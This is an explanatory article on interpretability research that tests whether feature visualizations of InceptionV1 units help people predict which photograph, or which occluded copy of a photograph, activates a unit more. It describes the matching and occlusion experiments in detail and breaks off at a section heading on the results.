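# Whether feature visualizations help people predict the effects of interventions on images

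## Units, feature visualizations and the claim that they show causes

A feature visualization is a synthetic image optimized to make one chosen part of an image-recognition network respond as strongly as possible. Researchers who study the insides of such networks use these images as explanations. If an image is full of curved lines, for example, the part probably detects curves. Many of these researchers also claim that the images show what causes the response, whereas photographs may show only what tends to accompany the cause. If they are right, people who have looked at the visualizations should be able to predict how the response changes when someone alters a photograph, for instance by covering a dog's head. Since 2020, researchers have been running experiments on people that bear on this prediction.

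### Units and activations

The networks in these experiments are convolutional neural networks, or CNNs. A CNN takes in an image as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), and passes it through a stack of layers made up of neurons. A neuron multiplies the numbers it receives from the layer below by a set of weights, adds up the products, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The weights come from training, so nobody chooses what each neuron does. Most of the work below uses InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, which learned its weights by sorting photographs from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled pictures, into categories.

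In a convolutional layer, neurons are grouped into channels. The neurons in a channel share the same weights and differ only in which patch of the image they take input from. If a channel responds to curves, its upper-left neuron responds to curves in the upper left of the image, and so on across the grid. Each image therefore produces a grid of numbers per channel.

A unit is whichever part of the network somebody wants to explain. In the occlusion experiment of 2021, and in the matching experiments that preceded it, a unit is an entire channel. Its activation for an image $x$ is the average over the channel's $N$ positions:

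$$a(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N} a_p(x)$$

A higher activation means a stronger response. A single neuron can be inactive most of the time. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) reports that one curve-detecting neuron in InceptionV1 gave a positive output in only 11% of cases across the dataset.

The obvious way to find out what a unit responds to is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and select the ones that activate the unit most. These photographs, called the unit's natural exemplars, are easy to find, and they are real pictures that anyone can recognize.

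### Building an image that maximizes a unit

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced another way, activation maximization. Instead of searching a collection, one treats the image itself as the thing to solve for. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, a survey of the technique, write the problem as

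$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; a(x)$$

or in words, find the image $x^*$ for which the unit's activation is highest. No formula gives the answer directly, so a program climbs towards it. It starts from random noise. For every pixel it computes the derivative of the activation, which is how much the activation would change if that pixel changed slightly, and it then nudges all the pixels in the direction that raises the activation:

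$$x \leftarrow x + \eta \, \frac{\partial a(x)}{\partial x}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. The program repeats this step many times. Training a network uses nearly the same arithmetic, but changes the weights instead of the image.

*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) made the technique popular in its present form. It reports that the procedure, run as stated, produces a kind of optical illusion for networks, an image full of fine-grained noise that activates the unit strongly but means nothing to a person. The article connects this with adversarial examples, which are images with small, carefully chosen changes that make a network misclassify them. The noise does drive the unit, but such patterns do not occur in real pictures, and nobody can learn from them how the unit behaves on photographs.

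The remedy is to subtract a penalty for looking unnatural:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \left[\, a(x) - \lambda R(x) \,\right]$$

$R(x)$ is a number that grows as the image becomes less like a natural picture, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily it counts. A common choice for $R$ is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so penalizes speckle. The noise returns if $\lambda$ is zero, while a very large $\lambda$ produces a useless flat grey image.

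Some methods get the same effect without an explicit penalty. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert shift the image by up to 16 pixels, rescale it by up to 5% and rotate it by up to 5 degrees at each of 2,560 steps. These changes disrupt noise patterns that work only when every pixel is in exactly the right place, while broader shapes survive.

Whichever constraint is used, a person has decided what counts as natural, and that decision affects the image. "Feature Visualization" places the methods on a spectrum. Weak constraints keep out misleading correlations but produce images that have less to do with real use. Strong constraints, such as a second network trained on photographs, produce realistic images, but it can be unclear which parts come from the unit and which from the second network. For example, if a unit responds to eyes, a strong enough constraint will draw a face around the eye because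 eyes in photographs have faces around them.

### The claim about causes

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert argue for using optimization, even though natural exemplars are readily available, because it can reveal what a model really responds to. The procedure, they write, "separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes." This sentence reappears almost word for word in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025).

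The standard illustration is a unit that responds to dog eyes. Its natural exemplars are photographs of dogs, in which the eyes nearly always appear with the rest of the face. Somebody who looks at nine such photographs cannot tell whether the unit responds to the eyes, the muzzle, the fur or the whole head. Feature visualization instead optimizes an image starting from noise. If only eyes raise the activation, no gradient pushes the pixels towards a muzzle, so the finished image should contain eyes and little else. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to explain the technique's expected advantage, then tests whether people benefit from it.

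The photographs that most strongly activate a unit can mislead readers about what it detects. Many of the top images for the curve neuron in *Curve Detectors* are pictures of clocks, so a reader who relied on those images alone might well think it detects clocks. Another InceptionV1 unit, described in *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1*, correlates best with cats but on closer inspection seems to detect whiskers pointing left.

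In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) make the boldest version of this argument. Optimizing an input for a curve detector reliably produces curves, and they argue that this establishes a causal link, since everything in the resulting image is there because it made the neuron fire more. They list seven lines of evidence for curve detectors, including drawn curves, rotated photographs and the weights. But they say that a feature visualization together with natural exemplars is already quite a strong argument, with the visualization providing the causal part.

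The argument is sound for a single step of the climb, because each nudge follows the derivative of the activation. It is weaker for everything a person sees in the finished picture, as a case in the 2017 article shows. One unit's visualization looked like the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. When the program was rewarded for producing several images that differed, some had no eyes at all, and the article concluded that the unit responds mostly to fur texture. Natural exemplars supported this, including a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur. Someone who saw only the single image would have wrongly thought that the eyes helped activate the unit. The article adds that the pressure towards variety can itself put unrelated details, such as eyes, into the images.

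There is a further gap, which has nothing to do with artefacts. A visualization shows where a unit's activation is highest, and Zimmermann and colleagues point out that one generally needs more than the extremes of a function to describe it. A toy case makes this concrete. Let $e$ and $m$ say how visible a dog's eyes and muzzle are, each from 0 to 1, and consider two units:

$$a_1 = e + 0.1\,m \qquad\qquad a_2 = 0.1\,e + m$$

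Two units could both reach their maximum activation, 1.1, when eyes and muzzle are fully visible, so a perfect optimizer would return the same picture for both. Covering the eyes might then lower the first unit's activation to 0.1 but the second's only to 1.0, while covering the muzzle would swap these values. Predicting the effect of covering something requires knowing how the activation falls from its peak, which the peak alone does not determine. Real visualizations may give hints about this, for instance through how often or how prominently a part appears across several images, but how much viewers can learn from such hints has to be tested.

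Finally, even if an image contains only causes, a person still has to recognize them for the claim to hold as advocates use it. Cammarata and colleagues, who are enthusiastic about the method, concede that reading feature visualizations "is a bit of a skill".

### Prediction as a test of understanding

Suppose one person thinks the dog unit responds to eyes and another thinks it responds to whole faces. They make the same predictions on ordinary photographs, because dog eyes appear there with the rest of the face, so even perfect predictions on those photographs favour neither view. Covering the muzzle in one copy of a photograph and the eyes in another distinguishes the two views. If the unit responds to eyes, it keeps nearly all its activation when the muzzle is covered and loses it when the eyes are covered. If it responds to whole faces, it loses some activation in both cases.

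Zimmermann and colleagues base their test on this reasoning, citing the computer scientist Judea Pearl's book *Causality* (2009) for the principle that understanding the causal relation between two variables implies understanding how changes in one affect the other. People who understand the cause should be able to predict the change, so failing to predict it counts against understanding, but predicting it correctly doesn't prove understanding because they could have used a lucky rule of thumb. It is also disputed whether covering a square of a photograph is a good enough intervention to be called causal.

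The format of the test goes back to Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), who complained in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that researchers judged explanations largely by a sense of "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed, among other things, simplified experiments that lay people can do, including forward and counterfactual simulation. In forward simulation, a person receives an explanation and an input and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, a person receives an explanation, an input and the output, and says what must change in the input to produce a different output. For the dog unit, a forward question would be "will this new photograph activate the unit strongly?", and a counterfactual question would be "this photograph activates the unit strongly; what would you change to stop that?"

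Open-ended answers to the counterfactual question are slow to collect and hard to score. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, therefore edited the inputs themselves and asked people to predict the model's behaviour on the edited versions instead. Zimmermann and colleagues simplified the task further for image units by having participants choose between two ready-made alterations. Their occlusion-prediction task derives from counterfactual simulation. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) had earlier used a matching task with the same kind of units in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. That task is a form of forward simulation, since it uses two different photographs and alters neither.

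Both tasks are two-alternative forced choices, a standard format in experimental psychology. The participant first sees reference images, which serve as the explanation of a unit, and then must pick which of two query images activates the unit more. (Doshi-Velez and Kim use the similar term "binary forced choice" for choosing the better of two explanations.) The format suits the problem because participants don't have to estimate activations as numbers, and every answer is either right or wrong.

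Someone who picks at random is right half the time, so chance level is 50%. Individual scores vary widely around it. Over 20 questions, a pure guesser gets between 6 and 14 right about 96% of the time, which is why experimenters pool the answers of many people over many units. People who have seen no explanation may also score above 50% without knowing anything about the unit, for example by assuming that a picture's main object is what matters. Testing whether an explanation helps therefore requires comparing people who saw it with people who answered the same questions without it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) makes the same comparison for language models, with a predictor guessing a model's answer to an altered question once without an explanation and once with it.

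If feature visualizations separate the causes of a unit's activation from its correlates, and people can interpret them, then people who have seen them should be better at judging which of two coverings leaves the unit's activation higher. They should answer more accurately than people who have seen no reference images, and also more accurately than people who have seen only the unit's natural exemplars.

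## Matching experiments: which of two photographs activates the unit more

Before anyone tested predictions about partly covered photographs, Borowski and colleagues asked the simpler question of whether feature visualizations tell people anything about a unit at all. Their matching task used units of InceptionV1. Earlier studies had asked people to predict a network's final decision. As far as they knew, theirs was the first to ask about a unit in the middle of the network. They also included a condition with photographs as references, which they intended only as an easy baseline for the visualizations to beat.

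### The laboratory set-up

Each trial shows nine reference images that activate the unit very strongly on the right of the screen and nine that activate it very weakly on the left. Between them are two query photographs, one strongly activating and one weakly activating. The participant picks the one that belongs with the images on the right by clicking a number from 1 to 3 beneath it, which also records their confidence. There is no time limit, and after each answer a green frame marks the correct photograph. For participants who knew nothing about networks, the experimenters called the images on the right a computer program's "favorite images".

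The researchers wanted participants to do as well as possible, so that the scores would give an upper bound on how much the references help, so they chose query photographs with extreme activations. They ran the 50,000 photographs of ImageNet's validation set through the network and ranked them by the unit's average activation. The weak query always came from the 20 lowest. Because of a small coding error, which the researchers disclose, the strong query came from those ranked 91st to 110th from the top, still within the top quarter of one percent. The natural reference images came from the same two ends of the ranking.

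The synthetic references came from the optimization method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, with a reward for variety so that the nine images would differ. The program made the images on the left by lowering the activation instead of raising it. These images pushed units well below zero, which was possible because the experimenters measured activations before the step that turns negative sums into zero.

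The visualizations activated their units about ten times as strongly as the photographs did. The authors tried to remove this difference by stopping the optimization as soon as an image reached the level of a strongly activating photograph. The resulting images had little colour contrast and hardly resembled anything meaningful, so participants saw the full-strength versions.

InceptionV1 contains nine blocks called Inception modules. Each has four parallel branches that receive the same input. Three process patches of different sizes (1×1, 3×3 and 5×5), and the fourth, the pooling branch, first summarizes neighbouring values. Experiment I tested 45 units, of which 36 were drawn at random, one from each branch of each module, and nine were chosen because they looked easy to interpret. The ten participants were all familiar with CNNs. Each completed 45 trials with synthetic references, 45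 with natural exemplars and 45 with no references. The query photographs for a given unit differed across these three conditions, so remembering an earlier answer did not help.

The experimenters also mixed in catch trials, in which one of the two queries was a copy of a reference image, so the answer was obvious. Participants missed 2 of 180, so they were evidently paying attention.

### Photographs beat the visualizations

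Participants chose correctly in 82 ± 4% of trials with synthetic references and 92 ± 2% with natural photographs as references. The margins are two standard errors of the average across participants, roughly a 95% interval. With the photographs, participants were more confident and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster.

Without reference images, participants performed close to chance, so any accuracy above 50% in the other two conditions came from the references. People got useful information from feature visualizations but, surprisingly, got more from ordinary photographs.

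Researchers tend to publish units that are clearer than most, and choosing such units probably helps people a little. Participants scored slightly higher on the nine units chosen for their clarity than on the random ones. The difference was not significant for synthetic references (p = 0.18) or natural ones (p = 0.59) alone, but it was significant when both kinds were pooled (p = 0.035). Even on the clearer units, participants did better with photographs than with visualizations.

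Accuracy varied a good deal between units. For one unit, four of the ten participants answered correctly with feature visualizations and nine with photographs; for another, those numbers were reversed. There were only ten answers per unit, and the authors warn that this analysis is noisy. They had the impression that units were hard when their reference images looked too different from each other for a viewer to find what they shared.

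Experiment II had 23 participants, 10 of them experts and 13 lay people, and covered 80 units from five of the nine modules. It dropped the no-reference condition and varied how many reference images participants saw:

| References on screen | Synthetic | Natural |
|---|---|---|
| 1 strongly activating image | 65 ± 5% | 73 ± 4% |
| 9 strongly and 9 weakly activating images | 72 ± 4% | 91 ± 3% |

The single-image condition resembles many publications, which present a unit with just one visualization. Participants in this condition were right about two times in three, even with query photographs from the extreme ends of the ranking.

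Other conditions between these two rows added either weakly activating images or more strongly activating ones, but not both. Either addition tended to raise accuracy, more so for natural references than for synthetic ones. The idea for this test came from a few participants in the first experiment, who had said that the images on the left were a crucial clue because they could rule out a query that clearly belonged on the left and choose the other one.

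With all 18 synthetic reference images on screen, participants scored 72% in this experiment, against 82% in Experiment I. Scores with natural references were nearly the same in both. The two experiments used partly different units and different people, and it is hard to say which caused the drop. The size of the visualizations' benefit is less stable than the ordering of the conditions.

Experts did not do significantly better than lay people (p = 0.44), although the authors had expected them to. Groups of 10 and 13 are too small to rule out a modest advantage, but both groups did clearly better with photographs than with feature visualizations. If reading feature visualizations is a skill, as Cammarata and colleagues suggested, the experts had not gained much of it from general experience with CNNs.

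Before the experiment, participants rated how well a set of synthetic images explained a set of photographs, on a scale from −100 to +100, and the average rating was about neutral. Several called the synthetic images exhausting to understand, although four said their first gut feeling about them was more reliable than further thought.

### How a participant can solve a trial

Suppose the images on the right show dogs, the images on the left show buildings, and the two queries are a spaniel and a church.

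1. Look for something that the images on the right have in common, such as dogs, fur or brown colours.
2. Do the same for the images on the left.
3. Compare each query with both groups.
4. Pick the query that looks more like the right-hand group, or rule out the one that looks more like the left-hand group.

Borowski and colleagues also write on their project page that the question comes down to which image in the centre is "more similar" to those on the right. In interviews, participants mentioned matching colours, edges, small objects, repeated patterns and the orientation of lines. Most said they had changed their strategy during the experiment, and lay people in particular said the feedback after each trial had taught them new strategies.

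None of these steps requires the participant to know which of the shared properties drives the unit. Take the first toy unit from the previous section, which responds mainly to a dog's eyes, with $a_1 = e + 0.1\,m$, and a participant who wrongly believes that it responds mainly to the muzzle, which amounts to predicting with $a_2 = 0.1\,e + m$. The spaniel faces the camera, so $e = m = 1$. The church has neither eyes nor muzzle, so $e = m = 0$. Then

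$$a_1(\text{spaniel}) = a_2(\text{spaniel}) = 1.1, \qquad a_1(\text{church}) = a_2(\text{church}) = 0$$

and the participant answers correctly with the wrong idea. More generally, if $h(x)$ is the participant's private estimate of how well a photograph $x$ fits the unit, the answer is right whenever

$$h(x_{\text{strong}}) > h(x_{\text{weak}})$$

When the two photographs come from opposite ends of a ranking of 50,000, many estimates $h$ satisfy this condition, including ones that track only things that usually appear with the cause.

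Participants need to understand even less about a unit to answer by elimination. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) gives an example of a trial from later work in this format. It is easy to conclude from the weakly activating references alone that the unit is not a corn detector, and grouping the images by subject then solves the trial. The pattern that the strongly activating images share is hard to describe, so a participant could answer correctly and with full confidence without being able to name anything the unit responds to.

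Something like this seems to have happened in the original data. For one unit, the decisive feature appeared to be small, either eyes or round, earth-coloured shapes. Its strongly activating visualizations contained eyes and earthy colours, but its weakly activating ones also contained eyes, along with shapes like limbs. For one participant, the strongly activating query photograph showed a frog, which could resemble either group. Eight of the ten participants still chose correctly for this unit with synthetic references. Borowski and colleagues report that they were "often surprised" when participants found the right photograph and did not know how the participants had done it.

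One objection is that natural exemplars won only because they are photographs, like the queries. The authors respond that people want explanations of how networks behave on natural inputs, so photographs are the right thing to test on. They add that participants should have predicted better with visualizations if these isolated the feature as precisely as advocates claim. This is only a partly convincing defence of the task.

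The choice of photographs is sound, but references and strong queries came from the same 110 images per unit, and photographs that close together in a ranking are bound to look alike. The 92% therefore measures how well people match extreme examples to other extreme examples, and is much weaker evidence about the ordinary photographs in between. The authors caution that less extreme queries might give different results.

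*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) reports results from the same task on 767 units from nine networks, with more than 130,000 answers. Participants again did better with natural exemplars than with feature visualizations, regardless of the network, and scored about 80% with exemplars. Accuracy fell sharply when the experimenters chose less extreme query photographs.

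### Repeating the result online

Results from ten people in a darkened room are weak evidence for a general claim, and testing people this way is expensive. The group wanted to run its next experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people complete small tasks for pay. In an appendix to their 2021 paper, Zimmermann and colleagues therefore first checked whether the matching result would hold there.

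They kept most of the design but changed four things. The experiment ran online and covered only units from the 3×3 branch, one for each of the nine modules. Each participant saw either synthetic or natural references, not both, which kept the session short. There were 130 participants per condition, 260 in all, instead of ten.

The sample size of 130 came from a power analysis, which calculates how many participants an experiment needs to detect an effect of a given size. The researchers expected online answers to be noisier than laboratory ones, so they simulated the experiment with deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They chose a sample that would give them an 80% chance of detecting a gap half as large as the one in the laboratory.

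Each participant completed one explained example, two practice trials, nine main trials and three catch trials. Thirteen people answered the same main trials that one laboratory participant had seen. The researchers set their exclusion rules before collecting data. They excluded and replaced anyone who failed more than one catch trial, always clicked on the same side, spent less than 15 seconds on the instructions, or finished in under 90 seconds or over ten minutes.

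Participants scored 84 ± 3% with natural references and 65 ± 3% with synthetic ones, so photographs again helped more, this time by 19 points. The paper reports that this gap in accuracy was 2.1 times the one in the laboratory. Part of that increase comes from the percentage scale, because scores near 100% have little room to differ. Measured in odds (right answers per wrong answer), the gap was only 1.35 times as large.

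The replication makes it unlikely that the ordering was peculiar to ten experts. It also lowers the estimate of how much the visualizations help, since online participants with a full set of references scored 65%, no better than laboratory participants did with a single synthetic image. One possible reason is that the online participants had less practice reading the strange images. They answered nine main trials each, while participants in Experiment I answered 45 per condition and had feedback after every one. The replication was not designed to test this explanation, and it had no condition without references.

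According to the 2021 paper, the idea of testing whether visualizations support causal understanding grew out of comments from reviewers and audiences on the first study. The project page lists Chris Olah, the first author of "Feature Visualization", among the commenters. Borowski's doctoral thesis, *Toward Understanding Visual Perception in Machines with Human Psychophysics* (2022), includes both studies. It distinguishes the matching task, which measures how informative visualizations are in general, from the later task, which measures causal understanding. Thomas Wallis, a co-author of both papers, had the first idea for how to test causal understanding in people. In the version that the group eventually ran, both query images are copies of the same photograph, each with a different part covered.

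## The 2021 occlusion experiment: how it was built

In the occlusion experiment of Zimmermann and colleagues, both query images are copies of a photograph that strongly activates the unit, each with a square patch covering a different part. To pick the copy that activates the unit more, participants must judge which patch lowers the activation less.

Three aims account for most of the design choices. The researchers wanted the two copies to differ as much as possible, to give people the best chance of doing well. They also wanted to test units from the whole depth of the network, and to let others add new kinds of explanation later without repeating the experiment.

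### What participants saw

Nine reference images for the unit appeared on the left of the screen. The uncovered photograph appeared on the right, with the two covered copies beneath it. Participants answered with the same 1-to-3 confidence click as in the matching task. The instructions again did not mention activations. Participants read that a machine "favored" some images and had to choose which of the two copies was "more favored".

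A participant therefore has to work out what the reference images have in common and then choose the copy in which more of it is still visible. Each patch covers about 16% of the picture, so at least two thirds of the pixels are the same in both copies. Participants can no longer find the answer by comparing subjects, such as a dog and a church.

Unlike the main matching experiments, this one had no weakly activating reference images. Those images had tended to raise accuracy in the matching task, so participants might have done a little better here with them. But publications usually present feature visualizations without them, so leaving them out made the test closer to how people normally see the technique.

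### Units and photographs

The experiment again uses InceptionV1, with the same model set-up as Borowski and colleagues, who took the implementation and trained weights from lucid, a software library for making feature visualizations. Anyone rebuilding the experiment needs these weights, because a unit's number identifies it only within one trained copy of the network.

Each of the nine Inception modules contributes two units, one drawn at random from its 3×3 branch and one from its pooling branch:

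| Module | Unit in the 3×3 branch | Unit in the pooling branch |
|---|---|---|
| mixed3a | 189 | 227 |
| mixed3b | 178 | 430 |
| mixed4a | 257 | 486 |
| mixed4b | 339 | 491 |
| mixed4c | 247 | 496 |
| mixed4d | 342 | 483 |
| mixed4e | 524 | 816 |
| mixed5a | 278 | 743 |
| mixed5b | 684 | 1007 |

All 18 units had already appeared in the first matching experiment. The occlusion experiment included no units from the 1×1 and 5×5 branches, and according to the paper, testing every unit would have cost too much. Choosing units at random guards against favoring units with attractive visualizations, but 18 is a small number from which to generalize to a whole network.

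The photographs came from a random subset of 599,552 ImageNet training images, about half the training set. Using a subset saved computing time, and it still had about twelve times as many images as the matching experiments had searched. The experiment reportedly followed the earlier procedure, in which a program resizes each image to 256×256 pixels and crops it to the central 224×224 before computing the unit's activation.

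For each unit, the researchers built 20 image sets, each with one query photograph and nine natural references. The 20 photographs that activated the unit most became the queries, and the next most activating ones became the references. No photograph was used twice for the same unit, so the sets took 200 photographs in all, and every one comes from roughly the top one in 3,000 for its unit. The experiment used only ten sets per unit, which gave 180 query photographs across the 18 units. Using several sets per unit keeps the result from depending on one odd picture.

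The researchers also considered whether the experiment might measure how well people recognize categories instead of what it was meant to test. This could happen if a unit's strongest photographs all belonged to one ImageNet category. They counted how many of the nine natural references had the same label as the query photograph and found little overlap. This is only partly reassuring, because ImageNet gives many dog breeds separate labels, so nine photographs of different dogs would also show little overlap.

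### Placing the patch

The patch is a square of 90×90 pixels on a 224×224 image. It therefore takes up 40% of the image's side and about 16% of its area:

$$\frac{90}{224} \approx 0.40 \qquad\qquad \frac{90 \times 90}{224 \times 224} = \frac{8{,}100}{50{,}176} \approx 0.16$$

A program fills the square with the average colour of the pixels it hides. The patch is almost invisible on a plain blue sky but shows up as a flat brownish square on a face. It removes detail but roughly keeps the region's overall colour, so it probably disturbs a unit that responds to a broad area of colour less than one that responds to a shape.

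Let $x$ be the uncovered photograph and $x_p$ the same photograph with the patch at position $p$. The program computes the activation $a(x_p)$ for the possible positions and keeps two of them:

$$p_{\text{high}} = \arg\max_p \; a(x_p) \qquad\qquad p_{\text{low}} = \arg\min_p \; a(x_p)$$

The copy with the patch at $p_{\text{high}}$ is the correct answer, because no other position for a patch of that size leaves the activation higher. The copy with the patch at $p_{\text{low}}$ is the wrong answer. The program chooses the two positions separately, so the patches can overlap.

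One detail matters for an exact rebuild. Zimmermann and colleagues write that they searched "among all possible" positions, but neither their main text nor their appendix gives a step size. If the patch stays inside the image and moves one pixel at a time, there are

$$(224 - 90 + 1)^2 = 135^2 = 18{,}225$$

positions per photograph, and the network has to process a new image for each one. For the 360 query photographs that the authors prepared (20 for each of 18 units), that makes about 6.6 million images. They report that generating all the stimuli took about 35 hours on one graphics card. That total also covers the feature visualizations and a second patch search for one of the reference conditions, so it does not reveal the step size. Ecosyste.ms' *causal-understanding-via-visualizations*, an index page for the experiment's public code, lists a folder called tools/data-generation for the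 scripts that made the stimuli, and that is the place to look for the exact value.

A coarser grid could miss the exact best and worst positions, so the two copies would differ slightly less in activation and the trials would be slightly harder.

The fixed size has a larger effect. The authors acknowledge that a patch of one size and shape limits how precisely they can cover the part of the image that drives a unit. For example, a unit might respond to a dog's eyes or to its whole face. If the face is 80 pixels wide in the photograph, a patch centred on the eyes also hides most of the muzzle, so a person with either idea about the unit would make the same prediction.

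### One trial in numbers

All the activations in this example are invented. Suppose a unit responds to dogs' eyes, and one of the photographs that activate it most strongly shows a spaniel on a lawn. The unit's activation on the uncovered photograph is 5.0. The program tries the patch everywhere, and the activation falls furthest, to 1.5, when the patch covers the spaniel's head. It stays highest, at 4.9, when the patch covers a corner of the lawn.

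| Image | Activation |
|---|---|
| Uncovered photograph | 5.0 |
| Copy A, lawn covered | 4.9 |
| Copy B, head covered | 1.5 |

Copy A is the correct answer. To express how far apart the two copies are, the authors use the relative activation difference, which is the gap between the activations of the two copies divided by the activation of the uncovered photograph:

$$d = \frac{a(x_{p_{\text{high}}}) - a(x_{p_{\text{low}}})}{a(x)} = \frac{4.9 - 1.5}{5.0} = 0.68$$

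The division accounts for differences in activation scale between units. A unit with activations of 50, 49 and 15 on the same three images would also have a relative difference of 0.68, although its raw gap would be ten times as large.

Now suppose that a different unit responds to fur, and that its activation on the same photograph is also 5.0. The spaniel's coat takes up most of the frame, and a patch can hide only a sixth of the picture. The lowest activation the program can find is 4.1 and the highest is 4.6, so

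$$d = \frac{4.6 - 4.1}{5.0} = 0.10$$

This trial still has a correct answer, and it counts as much towards a participant's accuracy as the first one. But there is much less to see, and even a participant who knows that the unit responds to fur would have to compare how much fur each patch hides. The researchers expected trials with a larger relative difference to be easier, and they could check this because they recorded the difference for every pair of copies.

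In the eye trial, a participant with synthetic references might notice eyes in all nine images and choose copy A. A participant with natural references might see nine dogs, conclude that the unit responds to dogs in general, and also choose copy A. Searching for the two most extreme positions makes this agreement more likely, because it tends to put one patch on the most informative part of the picture and the other on something irrelevant, often background.

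### Five kinds of reference

The query images were the same in all conditions. Only the references changed.

In the synthetic condition, participants saw nine feature visualizations, made the same way as in the matching experiments. If the advocates' claim about causes holds, these participants should predict more accurately than those in the other conditions.

The natural condition used nine strongly activating photographs, which had worked better than visualizations in the matching task. The occlusion task might have reversed that result, because it was designed so that people who confuse a cause with whatever usually accompanies it would do worse.

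The mixed condition combined the five most strongly activating natural references with four synthetic images optimized as a separate group. In practice, researchers often look at both kinds together. The authors thought that the visualizations might give participants precise information and the photographs might make it easier to understand, so the combination might help participants more than either kind alone.

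The blurred condition was a new attempt to make photographs more useful for this task. It used the same photographs as the natural condition, but a program blurred everything except one 90×90-pixel square, placed where the resulting image activated the unit most. The blur (a Gaussian filter of 21×21 pixels) hid the details but left a general impression of the scene. The sharp square marks the part of the image that matters most, roughly the reverse of the patch in the correct query copy, which hides a part that hardly matters. For the eye unit, participants would see nine blurry dogs with sharp heads, so they would not have to work out where to look.

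Finally, one group saw no references and answered from the query images alone. People without references had scored close to 50% in the matching task, but there was no reason to expect the same here, because someone who sees two copies of a spaniel photo with different parts covered can guess that the head matters more than the lawn. The baseline for the other four conditions is therefore this group's accuracy, not 50%.

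### One condition per person

In the laboratory, every participant had completed all the conditions, with different query photographs in each. In the occlusion experiment, each online participant saw only one kind of reference. The stated reason is that this makes the experiment easy to extend. Somebody with a new visualization method can recruit 50 people and compare their answers with the existing data, without rerunning the other conditions.

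A second advantage of this arrangement is that all the conditions can share the same query images, since no participant sees a photograph twice. Participants also can't carry what they learned about a unit from its visualizations into the condition without references. The disadvantage is that differences between people add noise to the comparison between conditions. A laboratory participant who is unusually good at the task raises the scores in every condition equally, whereas here such a person raises them in only one.

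### The session

The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The experimenters admitted only people from the United States, Canada, Great Britain, Australia, New Zealand and Ireland, to make it more likely that participants understood the instructions. The experimenters paid $1.95 for a session with references, which took about six and a half minutes on average, and $0.70 for a session without them, which took about three and a half.

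Each session began with a long explanation of one easy, artificial trial. The trial used unit 720 in the pooling branch of mixed5a, whose feature visualizations look fairly clearly like birds. The researchers used a photograph of a bird, a dog and some water from an image search engine and placed the patches by hand, one on the bird and one on the dog.

Participants then practised in blocks of four trials drawn at random from a pool of ten. They learned after each trial whether they had been right, and they repeated the practice, with a new draw each time, until they got a whole block right. The main part had 18 trials, one for each unit, and three catch trials scattered among them, all without feedback. The software placed the correct copy on the left or the right at random, and participants had to click a "Continue" button in the centre after each trial so that their cursor did not start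 nearer to one answer.

Each condition had 50 participants, five for each of the ten image sets. In each condition, every pair of covered copies therefore received five answers and every unit received 50, for a total of 900 main answers. That is a fair amount of data on a whole condition but little on any single photograph.

The authors fixed five checks before collecting data and kept only people who passed all of them:

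| Check | With references | Without references |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | A perfect block within five attempts | No perfect block needed |
| Catch trials | At least two of three right | At least two of three right |
| Variety of answers | At least one answer on the less-used side | At least one answer on the less-used side |
| Reading the instructions | At least 20 seconds | At least 15 seconds |
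| Whole session | 90 to 900 seconds | 40 to 900 seconds |

If a participant failed a check, the experimenters still paid them and offered the same session to someone else, up to three times in all. The five conditions needed 250 participants who passed, and 323 crowdworkers took part in total.

### Practice and catch trials without references

The two first authors picked the practice and catch trials by hand. They started from units with a reputation for being interpretable, generated all the image sets for them, and kept the ones they found easiest. Someone who looks carefully at the references should get these trials right, so a wrong answer suggests inattention or a misunderstanding of the task.

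This logic fails when there are no references, because a participant who sees only two covered copies of a photograph cannot know which one activates a particular unit more strongly, and a wrong answer may be sensible. The experimenters therefore dropped the requirement of a perfect practice block in that condition. They also changed its catch trials, replacing the wrong copy with a covered photograph from a different unit that appeared nowhere else in the experiment. Participants then had to choose between a covered copy of the original photograph and a covered copy of an unrelated one, and the right choice should be obvious to anyone paying attention.

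The checks were therefore less strict for the control group. Someone who clicks at random gets a block of four right one time in 16, and so passes the practice within five attempts about 28% of the time. They pass the catch trials half the time. About one random clicker in seven would get through both checks in the conditions with references, compared with one in two in the control condition, which had no references. If many workers had clicked carelessly, more of them would have remained in the control group and pulled its accuracy towards 50%, making the references look more helpful than they were. This bias is probably small, because the time limits and the rule about varied answers catch some of these people.

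The extra practice could have an effect in the same direction. People with references had to practice until they completed a block without errors, with feedback after every trial, so they may have improved at the task for reasons unrelated to what the references show.

### The first authors as participants

Roland Zimmermann and Judy Borowski, the two first authors, also took the test, answering the trials of all ten image sets in all five conditions. Online workers might do badly because they are bored or confused, which is unlikely for people who designed the task. The authors treat these scores as an upper bound on what participants could achieve.

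Before answering any trials, they labelled which patch in the query images hid more of the main object, for use in a separate analysis. They then did the condition without references, followed by the synthetic and natural conditions (one did the synthetic condition first, the other the natural), the mixed condition, and finally the blurred one. They saw the same query images in every condition.

Because of this repetition, the authors' scores are better evidence of the task's general difficulty than of which explanation works best. Before the blurred condition, they had already seen both visualizations and photographs for every unit, and they may have remembered their conclusions. They completed the condition without references first, so the references they saw later in the session could not affect those answers, but they had already worked with the same 18 units in the matching study. The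 250 crowdworkers' scores are better evidence for comparing conditions.

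## What participants gained from feature visualizations and from natural images

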